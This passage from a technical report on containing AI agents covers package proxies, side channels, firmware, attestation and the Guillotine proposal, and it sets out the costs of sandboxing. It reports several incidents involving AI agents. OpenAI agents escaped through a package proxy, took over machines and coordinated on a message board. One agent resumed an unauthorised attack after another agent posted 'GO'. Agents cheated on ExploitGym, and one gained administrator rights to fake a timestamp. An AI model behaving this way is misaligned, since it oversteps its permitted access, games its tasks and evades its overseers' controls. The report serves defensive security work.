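Besides the filter, three flaws in Claude Code support Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components. Outsiders reported them between mid-2025 and January 2026, and all three let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. The table compares Anthropic's record with OpenAI's.

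| Component | Origin | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hypervisors, gVisor and system call filters | Established | Keep the agent's code in | Held |
| Anthropic's allowlist filter | Custom | Pass on permitted requests | Files could leave |
| Claude Code's start-up code | Custom | Read a project's settings | A stranger's code could run |
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Established | Fetch packages on request | Agents reached the internet |
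| OpenAI's outbound network controls | Not stated | Refuse direct connections | Held on July 9 |
| Linux kernel under OpenAI's proxy | Established, with a known flaw | Keep the proxy's code in | Agents took over the machine |

Both custom components failed, but so did two established ones. What a component has to do seems to matter at least as much as whether it is custom or established. A hypervisor or network block enforces a fairly simple rule, since almost nothing may pass. A filter or proxy has to accept some of an agent's requests and refuse others that may look much the same, so its designers have more ways to get the rule wrong. The evidence is only six entries from two companies that chose what to publish, so it can't settle the question, but it suggests that operators should review the components on permitted routes first, whoever wrote them.

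A company might respond by replacing a large proxy with a small one of its own. Artifactory's CVE record shows that much of its attack surface comes from package formats and administrative functions that a single team of agents may never need. Its long use in industry was also weaker evidence of security than it appeared, because few of its users had any reason to attack it. A component's age is evidence of its security only if it has faced attackers like the ones the operator now expects.

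But when a company writes its own proxy, nobody outside has a reason to look for flaws in it, and the company must find and repair them alone. Small size would not have prevented Anthropic's failure either. Its filter worked as intended, but the rule was wrong because it considered only destinations. A reviewer could have read every line, or even proved that the code met its specification, and still approved it. A company that writes its own filter should therefore have someone list everything the permitted services can do, as well as checking the code.

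Operators can often avoid the choice by putting a simple, established component, such as a virtual disk, where the agent can reach it, and keeping the new code that selects and downloads packages on a machine the agent cannot contact.

### Alternatives to a package proxy

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, a critic of OpenAI's design whom The Stack interviewed, considers a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary" for providing packages. He would have agents ask people or outside agents to place packages in a read-only location. He also mentions one-way hardware links for high-security tests. Anthropic's repair to Cowork suggests another option, a single-purpose gateway. The table shows what each option would add to the billing agent's TCB for the property "cannot reach the internet", assuming a firewall blocks everything else.

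| Alternative | What it adds to the TCB | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only packages on a virtual disk | Nothing beyond the sandbox's existing disk code | Someone imports a malicious package |
| Read-only packages on a server | The server, if it has any route to a machine with internet access | As above, or agents misuse the server |
| Transfers that a person approves | The reviewer, the request system and the machine that downloads packages | The reviewer approves a harmful request |
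| Narrow gateway | The gateway, its operating system, rules and credentials | The rules permit too much, or the new code has flaws |
| One-way link into the sandbox's network | The link's hardware and installation | Someone adds another connection that leads out |

#### A read-only store

The company could download a set of Python packages on a separate machine, check them, and save them in a disk image. It would then attach the image to each microVM as a read-only disk. The agent would read packages through the virtual disk code that every microVM already needs, and no proxy would have an internet connection that the agent could use.

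This would also close the message board, as long as the image is read-only. If many sandboxes share one image, a flaw that let an agent write to it could let agents leave notes for one another. As a second check, the company can make the image file read-only on the host too. A store that downloads missing packages when agents ask for them is not read-only. It needs an internet connection, and each request can change what other agents see, so it is a package proxy again.

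Ensuring that the packages are genuine is a separate property, and its TCB includes the people and programs that fill the store. OpenAI's agents had replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's storage with their own, although the company found no sign that any workload ran it. A read-only store would prevent an agent from making such a change from its sandbox, but an outside attacker could still publish a malicious package and wait for someone to import it. The machine that downloads and checks packages should therefore run in a sandbox too.

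#### Transfers that a person approves

The billing agent may need a library that nobody put in the store. It could send a request to an employee, who would decide whether to import the package. But the agent can also use the request to get data out of the sandbox, by hiding it in the text or by asking for a package whose name contains a secret. If the employee searches for that name online, the search sends the secret outside. The request form should accept only a package name and version, and the system should look these up in a saved copy of the public index.

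People also get tired of approving requests, as users of Claude Code did. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% by giving Claude Code a sandbox in which most actions needed no approval. Requests for new packages should be much rarer than requests to run commands, so a reviewer could give each one more attention.

The risk also depends on how the company responds to a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer approves one harmful request in 20. An agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. If someone stops the agent after the first refusal, the chance is 5%.

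Keirstead would also accept an AI agent as the reviewer, which would be faster but would add to the TCB a model that reads requests from an agent it may not be able to trust. In OpenAI's summary of the incident, one agent paused an attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A reviewing model would need much better protection against such messages. A fixed rule about which packages it may import would limit the harm if it failed.

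#### A narrow gateway

A gateway suits a company whose agents need new packages too often for manual approval. It could accept the name and version of a Python package, check them against a list of permitted packages, and return the file. The side that agents can reach would have no function for uploading files, fetching an arbitrary address or managing accounts. OpenAI's July rebuild tried to restrict a large product by blocking individual functions, most of which would not exist in a gateway built for one purpose.

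The gateway still has an internet connection, so it and its operating system remain in the TCB. It should not unpack or run the packages it delivers, since that would let the author of a malicious package attack it. If it checks each agent's identity, every agent should have its own short-lived credential that only allows downloads. A filter behind the gateway, like the one suggested earlier for the package proxy, would add a second layer of protection.

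#### One-way hardware links

A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. One common design has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending a signal back. If the company points the diode towards the sandboxes, packages can enter, but the agent can't send data out through the link, even if the software at both ends is full of flaws. The diode takes far more code out of the TCB than any filter can, and replaces it with a small piece of hardware.

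The diode must be installed the right way round and be the only connection, so the people who install the network are also in the TCB. A diode does not check what it carries, so a malicious package can pass through it in the permitted direction. Ordinary downloads won't work because the receiving computer cannot request a file or report that part of it is missing. Operators have to choose the packages in advance and use special software that sends everything without waiting for a reply, often more than once.

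A second difficulty is specific to AI agents. In most products the model runs on servers outside the sandbox, sends commands in and receives the results. A one-way link would block the results. To keep the link one-way, the operator would have to put the model, the program around it and the sandbox together on the closed side. That may be practical for an AI company testing its own models, but not for a company that rents a model over the internet. Even then, the corrected invoice.py eventually has to leave. If an employee copies it out on a portable drive, the employee, the drive and the computer that reads it become part of the boundary.

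## What stays trusted under every sandbox

Replacing a container with a microVM, or a package proxy with a disk image, changes much of the billing agent's TCB. The TCB still includes the physical processor, the firmware that starts the machine, and the management software that controls what runs there and with which credentials. Comparisons of sandbox products often leave these parts out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, for example, excluded processor side channels and attacks on management software from their tests.

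### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through indirect evidence, such as how long an operation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone with a precise clock can work out the password character by character.

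Processors can leak information in a similar way. They keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the caches and affect the timing of later work. Another program on the same processor may be able to measure this difference in timing. Spectre, one of the first attacks of this kind, became public in January 2018.

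Most side channels only leak data, so they don't let an agent take over the host unless they leak something like an administrator's password. They are also slow. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers read a login token from a neighbouring program on Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the attack. At 12 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 21 seconds to leak and a one-gigabyte file about 21 years. Passwords and keys are therefore most at risk, and an operator can reduce the risk by keeping them off machines that run agents.

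### Whether microVMs stop them

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) ran known attacks on an Intel server, both between ordinary programs and between Firecracker microVMs. They concluded that the virtual machine adds negligible protection against these attacks. One leak worked between microVMs but not between ordinary programs. Firecracker's small size makes no difference here, because the guest's instructions run directly on the processor without passing through Firecracker's code.

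Protection has to come from processor updates and from the host and guest kernels. AWS's advice for Firecracker hosts at the time left out a Linux setting that stops most of the leaks, although most Linux distributions turn it on by default. AWS did advise operators to turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. Turning it off can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, and some Spectre leaks still worked with it off. AWS told the researchers that extra measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this protection by itself and planned to update its advice.

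In 2025, VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, showed that these attacks can work on a commercial cloud. Its attack, L1TF Reloaded, combined two processor flaws that had been known since 2018 and already had fixes. On Google Cloud, it took a web server's secret key from another virtual machine within hours. The researchers rented whole machines for the tests so that no real customer was at risk, according to CyberScoop. Google paid them more than $150,000, and both Google and AWS patched their systems.

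On AWS, the same attack reached only non-sensitive host data, because AWS's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. The earlier fixes had dealt with each flaw separately, but this design protected customers from a combination of flaws that nobody had anticipated.

Another attack from 2025, VMScape, let a guest read the memory of QEMU, the large VMM. SecurityWeek reports that it leaked 32 bytes per second on one type of AMD processor, and that researchers found and copied a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists every generation of AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected. Linux now clears the processor's stored predictions after a guest runs and before the VMM resumes.

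Researchers found more such flaws in 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes one that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that in November, Google Cloud told customers with some AMD-based virtual machines to install operating system updates and then stop and restart the machines. A flaw in China's Loongson processors can leak host data even to a virtual machine. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that software cannot fix it, so owners must replace the processor or turn off multithreading.

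### A channel through shared files

Side channels can also carry messages between two sandboxes that are meant to be separate. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the host's page cache, where Linux keeps recently read file data in memory. If two sandboxes use the same file on the host, one can tell from timing whether the other has read it recently. The paper found this signal with Docker, both of gVisor's main methods, and Kata virtual machines under QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker.

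Storage settings mattered more than the type of sandbox. The timing signal disappeared when virtual disks bypassed the host's page cache or kept their data on a dedicated physical device instead of in ordinary host files. In one test, the signal revealed broad kinds of activity on a website in another sandbox, such as certain administrator actions, but not the data itself.

A shared, read-only package disk stops agents from leaving files for one another, which OpenAI's agents did on the package proxy. Agents sharing the disk might still exchange information slowly through the pattern of what they read. An operator who needs to prevent this should turn off host caching for that disk.

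### Defences against side channels

The surest defence is to avoid sharing hardware. AWS gives each "fixed performance" virtual machine its own processor cores for as long as the machine runs. Cheaper "burstable" machines may use the same core at different times, and at each switch the hypervisor clears what the previous customer left behind. Some machines still share the largest cache with others on the same server, but customers can pay for a physical server of their own.

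These measures separate AWS's customers from one another, but one customer's agents may still share cores inside a rented virtual machine. The billing company can give each sensitive workload its own machine and put only agents that are allowed to see the same data on a shared one.

### When the sandbox has a GPU

The billing agent's model runs in an AI company's data centre on GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations, so the agent's sandbox needs no GPU. But an agent that trains or tests AI models may need a GPU inside its sandbox, which adds to the TCB in several ways.

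GPU drivers are very large. AMD's, the largest driver in Linux, has millions of lines, although much of that is automatically generated lists of hardware details. In an ordinary container, the agent can send requests directly to the driver in the host kernel. A seccomp filter cannot check most of what these requests contain, and gVisor passes the ones it supports to the same driver.

The software that connects a GPU to a container is another risk, because it runs on the host with administrator rights. In 2024, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its version that could give a malicious container image access to the host's files (CVE-2024-0132).

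A GPU can also read and write the machine's main memory directly. An operator who gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine can run the driver in the guest kernel, where a driver flaw does not by itself endanger the host. The host then relies on the IOMMU to stop the GPU from accessing the host's memory. The table shows what each arrangement adds to the TCB for the property "code in the sandbox cannot take over the host".

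| Arrangement | Where the GPU driver runs | What it adds to the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs elsewhere, no GPU in the sandbox | On the model's servers | Nothing |
| Ordinary container with a GPU | Host kernel | The driver and the software that connects the GPU |
| gVisor with GPU support | Host kernel | The same, though the agent can make fewer kinds of request |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Guest kernel | The IOMMU and the host code that assigns the GPU |
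| Several virtual machines sharing a GPU | Guest kernels, often with a manager on the host | Usually the sharing software as well |

Firecracker has no GPU support, so operators who want a GPU in a virtual machine need a larger VMM such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor.

Operators can also have the agent write and test most of its code in a sandbox without a GPU, then submit a job to a separate GPU machine that holds no credentials and no other customer's data. The agent can reach the service that accepts jobs, so that service needs the same care as a package proxy.

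### Firmware and boot

Firmware is software stored on a machine's chips. Some of it starts the machine before the operating system loads, and some runs inside devices such as disks and GPUs. An attacker who replaces the start-up firmware can control every kernel that starts afterwards, even a verified one, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the change.

Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. It has its own firmware and network connection, so it belongs in the TCB even when it has no part in running the sandbox. In June 2025, CISA listed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in one widely used kind of controller firmware, as exploited by attackers.

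With secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the maker's signature on the next stage before running it. AWS also uses a dedicated security chip to block unauthorised firmware changes, according to conference slides from AWS (2026). Operators with their own servers can install signed updates and keep management controllers on a network that no sandbox can reach.

If an agent could alter the firmware of a GPU that later passes to another sandbox, the IOMMU might still protect the host, but the next user's data would be exposed. The GPU's firmware is therefore in the TCB for keeping users' data separate, even where it is outside the TCB for protecting the host.

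### Schedulers, cloud identity and stored secrets

A cluster manager such as Kubernetes chooses a machine for each sandbox. An attacker who controls the cluster manager can start a new program on the host outside any sandbox, and so does not need to escape from a microVM. OpenAI's agents gained this kind of control in July 2026, after they took over the package proxy.

The scheduler also affects side-channel attacks, since most of them require the attacker and victim to share a machine. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in cloud schedulers that let them place their programs on the same machine as a chosen target's. They succeeded on common open-source systems and on Microsoft's Azure Functions, and proposed a scheduler that makes such placement harder.

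An agent can also get around a strong sandbox through the machine's cloud identity. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal service. If the sandbox can reach this service, the agent may receive all the machine's permissions. The operator should block the service from the sandbox and give the machine few permissions in case the block fails. For the same reason, machines that run agents should not be able to read all the cluster's secrets.

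Whoever decides when to update the sandbox software is part of this layer too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but some products took far longer to adopt new versions. In May 2026, one of the five products still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted in February 2025.

### Attestation

An operator may want proof that a machine runs the approved firmware and kernel before giving it credentials or starting an agent on it. Attestation provides such proof in three steps:

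1. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, and protected hardware records the fingerprints.
2. The hardware signs the record, together with a random number from the operator, using a key that never leaves it. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
3. The operator checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match an approved list.

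Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is secure. A host can prove that it runs an approved kernel even if that kernel has a serious flaw. A report made at start-up also may not reveal that an attacker took over the machine later. Unmitigated Risk therefore recommends requiring a fresh report for each important operation, such as signing a certificate, and listing approved software in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. Apple does something similar in its Private Cloud Compute service, where users' devices send data only to servers whose fingerprints appear in such a log.

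*Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023), a research project, gives Firecracker microVMs a virtual version of the security chip that many computers use for attestation. The host provides this virtual chip, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the host before relying on the chip.

### Confidential computing protects the guest

Confidential computing uses the processor to encrypt a virtual machine's memory and protect it from the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Cloud customers use them so that the provider, or an attacker who has taken over the provider's hypervisor, cannot read their data. Attestation lets the customer verify that the protection is on.

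Containing an agent is the reverse problem, because it means protecting the host from the guest. If the billing company puts its agent in a confidential virtual machine, the agent can still attack KVM, the VMM and every reachable service. Monitoring also becomes harder, because the host can no longer inspect the agent's memory. Confidential computing is more useful for protecting the controls around an agent, as in the *Airlock* proposal, or for keeping a model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

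Its protection from the host has also failed several times. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes an attack that can give a hostile host control over confidential virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. AMD says it has released updates. In September 2026, researchers with control of the server and physical access to its memory defeated both AMD's and Intel's protections, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more attacks on AMD's version. One could also be used to forge attestation reports, so customers could no longer rely on them to detect a dishonest host.

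Chip makers do not promise to stop every attack. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD says that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent one group of side channels, and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for confidential virtual machines, aims to show customers that their machine is in a real data centre. This would help against attackers who need physical access, but not against the data centre's own staff.

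### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware for containing very powerful AI models. It would contain the model itself, whereas most sandboxes contain the code that an agent runs. The design has no prototype.

The hypervisor and the model would run on separate processor cores with separate memory and caches, so timing would reveal very little about the hypervisor to the model. The hypervisor could pause the model and read all its memory, but the model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To use a GPU, disk or network, the model would write a request in a small shared area, and the hypervisor would check it before contacting the device. The hypervisor would also be formally verified, and the hardware would show signs of tampering.

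If these protections fail, staff could use physical ones. The strongest of Guillotine's six isolation levels involve disconnecting the power and network cables, damaging the cables so that someone must replace them, or destroying the equipment. Tightening the isolation would take votes from three of the seven administrators and relaxing it would take five, so four administrators won over by the model could not release it, and the other three could still restrict it. The system would also be disconnected if the hypervisor lost contact with the administrators' console.

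In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Schneier (2025) says the motive for the hypervisor design is a lack of technical means to enforce AI safety policies. Parts of the design resemble existing systems.

| Guillotine's proposal | Closest equivalent in use |
|---|---|
| Separate cores and memory for the hypervisor and the model | AWS dedicates cores to some virtual machines, and runs storage and network code on separate hardware |
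| Formally verified hypervisor | AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, with a proof of most main functions |
| Attestation before the model starts | Available on many servers |
| Physical disconnection after a vote | Emergency power switches, usually without a vote |

The harder problem may be deciding when to use these controls. Guillotine relies on a "misbehavior detector" to flag trouble, and the design includes it in the TCB without specifying how it works. If the detector misses a harmful plan, the hypervisor will correctly carry out every request that looks reasonable. Sending all GPU traffic through the hypervisor would also add work to the busiest part of an AI system, and there is no prototype to measure how much this would slow the model down.

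### Recommendations for AI data centres

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gives the best-known recommendations for high-security AI data centres. It defines five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to a summary by Mickens and colleagues, from level two upwards weights stay only on servers, and at levels four and five models run under confidential computing.

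For the highest level, RAND also recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that holds the weights and only lets users run the model. The data limits are partly in use, since Anthropic announced preliminary ones in May 2025, but the special hardware is still a proposal.

RAND's main concern is theft of a model's weights, but some of its measures, such as limiting the speed of outgoing data, would also help contain an agent. In an invented example, if the weights take up one terabyte and the outgoing link carries one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days. That would give staff time to notice, while ordinary text answers would hardly be affected. A stolen password could still leave over the same link almost instantly, so a speed limit does not replace control over where data may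 go.

RAND's advice to use confidential computing conflicts with Guillotine's approach to monitoring, because Guillotine's hypervisor must be able to read the model's memory and confidential computing is designed to prevent that. An operator who wants both would have to run the monitor inside the protected environment, use attestation to show that it is the approved version, and find a way to protect it from the model running in the same environment.

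## What restricting an agent costs

Researchers have published timings for containers, gVisor and microVMs, and AI companies have described what happened when they tightened their own sandboxes. Restrictions add modest computing overhead for most agents, but lost abilities and delayed work are usually bigger drawbacks.

### Start-up time

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, tested Docker, gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker on one eight-core server and averaged five runs of each test. Both work for Edera, which sells a competing product, so their results for Edera need more caution than those for the other four. They measured start-up time from the first request to a working container, excluding downloads.

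| System | Start-up time | Arithmetic test, events per second | Time to build the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | 368 | Baseline |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 | At least 1.6 times Docker's |
| Kata Containers | 1.91 s | 367 | About 1.6 times Docker's or more |
| Firecracker | 2.42 s | 184 | Did not run |

Firecracker's poor results here are weak evidence about its design. Moore and Zenla suspect that the software they used to launch it used the four processor cores inefficiently, and the kernel build needed more memory than that software could handle.

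An extra second or two makes little difference to a coding agent's running time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 software tasks in ordinary containers, and a typical task took between 5 and 11 minutes. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Most of that was spent adjusting file ownership in container images that averaged 3.5 GB, so an operator would save more time by shrinking the image than by choosing a weaker sandbox.

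Startup time matters more for short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. At Moore and Zenla's speeds, gVisor would take about 14 times as long to start as the command takes to run, and Firecracker about 48 times. Sandlock is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into the host kernel, but this leaves the host kernel exposed, as a container does.

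Operators can avoid most of the delay by starting sandboxes in advance or by using one sandbox for many commands. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) explains that web search agents can share one container of tools across requests, but coding agents usually need a separate container for each request, because each agent changes files that its next command relies on.

### Why the overhead depends on the work

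In Moore and Zenla's tests, gVisor and Kata did arithmetic as fast as Docker but took much longer to build a kernel. Arithmetic runs directly on the processor in all these systems, but a build opens thousands of files and starts many small programs, and each of these steps needs a kernel. In a web server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15.

MicroVMs have a different pattern of overhead because the guest kernel handles most system calls without involving the host. Kata and Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker. Kata's build may have been slow because of how it accesses files on the host.

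A short formula gives the effect on a whole job. If a share *s* of the job's time goes on operations that become *k* times slower, the job takes

1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

times as long as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox makes work with small files three times slower. The billing program's test suite takes 60 seconds, half of it spent opening and reading small files, so *s* is 0.5 and the suite now takes 120 seconds. A numerical job that runs for an hour and spends two seconds reading its data takes only four seconds longer.

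A coding agent's workload resembles running a test suite. Zheng and colleagues found that tests took 73% of the time agents spent on commands with one model and 45% with another. The operator of the billing agent should therefore time the agent's real test suite in each sandbox before choosing one, since a general benchmark may give very different results.

Storage settings can change *k* a lot. *Airlock*, the design that puts an agent's controls in a separate confidential virtual machine, slowed reads of files already in memory by less than 1%. But when a program forced each small write onto the disk before continuing, as databases often do, the typical write took 2.5 times as long. Keeping temporary test data in the sandbox's memory would avoid much of this slowdown.

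### How much of the delay users notice

*Airlock* also timed 12 agent tasks, six times each. Local work took 33% longer, up from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but whole tasks took only 7% longer, up from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agents spent over 70% of their time waiting for the model, which runs elsewhere. The agents ran in a virtual machine in both cases, so the comparison measures only the time added by moving the controls into a second one. Keeping a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions added another 3.6 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection had to wait for its log entry.

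*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports a similar imbalance. gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads took 20–40% longer, which the paper describes as unimportant because the model does not wait for file operations. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly calls online services, but a coding agent has to wait for its tests to finish before it can choose its next step. In Zheng and colleagues' tasks, the model accounted for only 40–45% of the total time.

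Faster models will make sandbox overhead more noticeable. If the model calls in *Airlock*'s tests had taken a tenth of the time, and nothing else had changed, the sandbox would have made whole tasks take 24% longer instead of 7%.

### Memory

Memory, more than processor time, limits how many agents fit on a server. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent used about 185 MB while waiting for the model, but some commands raised this to 2 to 4 GB for a second or two. At those peaks, a server with 128 GB has room for 32 to 64 agents, whose commands would use less than 36% of its processing power.

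Containers can share spare memory, so an operator can run more agents than would fit if they all reached peak memory use at once. If several do peak together, the host can run out of memory and the kernel then kills a process. An agent may lose everything it has worked out so far. A virtual machine with a fixed 4 GB avoids that risk, but most of its memory goes unused most of the time.

Virtual machines are also slowed less by other programs on the same machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how fast one program could obtain memory as seven others joined it, one every ten minutes. Memory allocation slowed in ordinary containers and in gVisor as the load grew, and gVisor was slower to begin with. Firecracker's speed stayed steady because the guest kernel was allocating memory it already had. An operator who wants predictable test times may find that steadiness worth the idle memory.

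### What no longer works

Some programs fail under gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker because it lacks some system calls, and *Sandlock* mentions build tools that depend on small details of how Linux behaves. The worst failures are those whose cause is unclear. If one of the billing program's tests fails only because of a gap in gVisor, the agent may spend an hour trying to fix code that was already correct.

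MicroVMs avoid such gaps, but if a cloud provider does not support them inside its rented virtual machines, the operator has to rent a whole physical server. Moore and Zenla put the starting price at Amazon above $4 an hour in January 2025, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. The physical server is much larger, so the price difference for the same capacity is smaller. If 40 agents shared a $4 server, each would cost 10 cents an hour, but a company with one agent would pay the full $4.

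Firecracker's lack of GPU support costs the billing agent nothing, but it may rule Firecracker out for an agent that trains models.

Developers lose smaller conveniences too. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday functions on five microVM sandboxes for Macs. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. None of the five notified programs in the sandbox when a file changed on the Mac, so a tool that reruns tests whenever the developer saves a file would not detect the change. Three of the five could not open a new network port to a running sandbox, so a developer who wanted to look at a test website had to restart the sandbox.

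Zheng and colleagues' agents spent about 10% of their command-running time installing packages, or roughly 1–2% of the total task time. A read-only disk of packages may save some of that time. Its main drawback is that the agent may need a package that isn't on the disk.

### Working without the internet

Some tasks are impossible without internet access. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent one such task. The spreadsheet it had to complete referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach from its offline sandbox. Other agents needed a protein database file that they could not download.

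To measure how much ability a restriction removes, researchers would have to give an agent the same tasks with and without the internet and count the correct results. Timing studies cannot measure this. *Airlock*, for instance, did not check whether its agents' answers were right.

Comparing an agent's scores with and without internet access can mislead, because an agent with access may copy an answer instead of working it out. In the ExploitGym hacking tests, OpenAI found that most of the agents involved in the break-in had obtained the correct answer by cheating. In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with the internet and 45 without it, so the restriction seems to reduce its score by 15 tasks. If the agent copied 12 of the 60 answers, it solved only 48 tasks honestly, and the real reduction is 3.

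OpenAI has since accepted this drawback for its most advanced models. Campbell (2026) reported the decision in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built. An AI company can do this because it chooses the training tasks and can supply the files they need. The billing company can't predict every manual page or library its agent will need, so it would have to combine an offline sandbox with some way to request material.

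### The people who work with the sandbox

A sandbox can save people work. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This leaves users more time for each remaining prompt, but the figure does not measure whether they read those prompts more carefully.

Setting up the sandbox also takes work. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who use coding agents, only 26 (38%) ran the agent in a sandbox. Among the 33 who had ever used one, eight complained about networking, eight about having to set up all their tools again, and seven about sharing files. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. The survey was informal. Many respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university contacts, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary programmers may be even lower.

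SideKernel is designed to remove these annoyances, but some of its solutions weaken the boundary. It automatically shares the user's current folder with the agent, so the agent can destroy anything in it. It also makes any port the agent opens available on the Mac. Prasakis lists this as a risk because a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there. An operator has to weigh these risks against the chance that users will otherwise run the agent with no sandbox.

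The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork had reliability problems because it ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes commands and results between the model and its tools. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach. However, a program on the user's computer must now handle the virtual machine's output safely.

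Companies' security software cannot see inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic advises other developers to expect customers' questions about this and plan for them early. Its chat service avoids this problem by running code on Anthropic's own servers, but the agent there has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. Anthropic acknowledges that these restrictions limit what Claude can do as well as the harm it can cause.

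### Delays to research

When it disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail in August. The company had stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to release. Many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments on August 18, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

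Sandboxing accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI also used the time to extend its monitoring and gather evidence about its models' behaviour, and it had early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Some of the delay also came from adding protection late. A company that separates its workloads from the start still has to do the engineering, but it doesn't have to stop everything to do it.

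Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A sandbox mostly slows ordinary processors, while monitoring by AI models uses the same scarce hardware as the agents. Monitoring an agent may therefore cost a company like OpenAI more than sandboxing it.

### When expected tools are missing

A restriction can also change what an agent does. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in the July incident and found that they had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings and exploit weaknesses. They did so most when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. The agent with the spreadsheet, for example, tried to attack the package proxy to reach the files.

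Another agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time, but the website had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, gained administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI had also noticed that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a limit of the sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying.

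Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. This does not prove that missing tools cause probing, because unsolved tasks are also harder and keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning used the board more. An experiment that removed tools from randomly chosen tasks would separate these causes.

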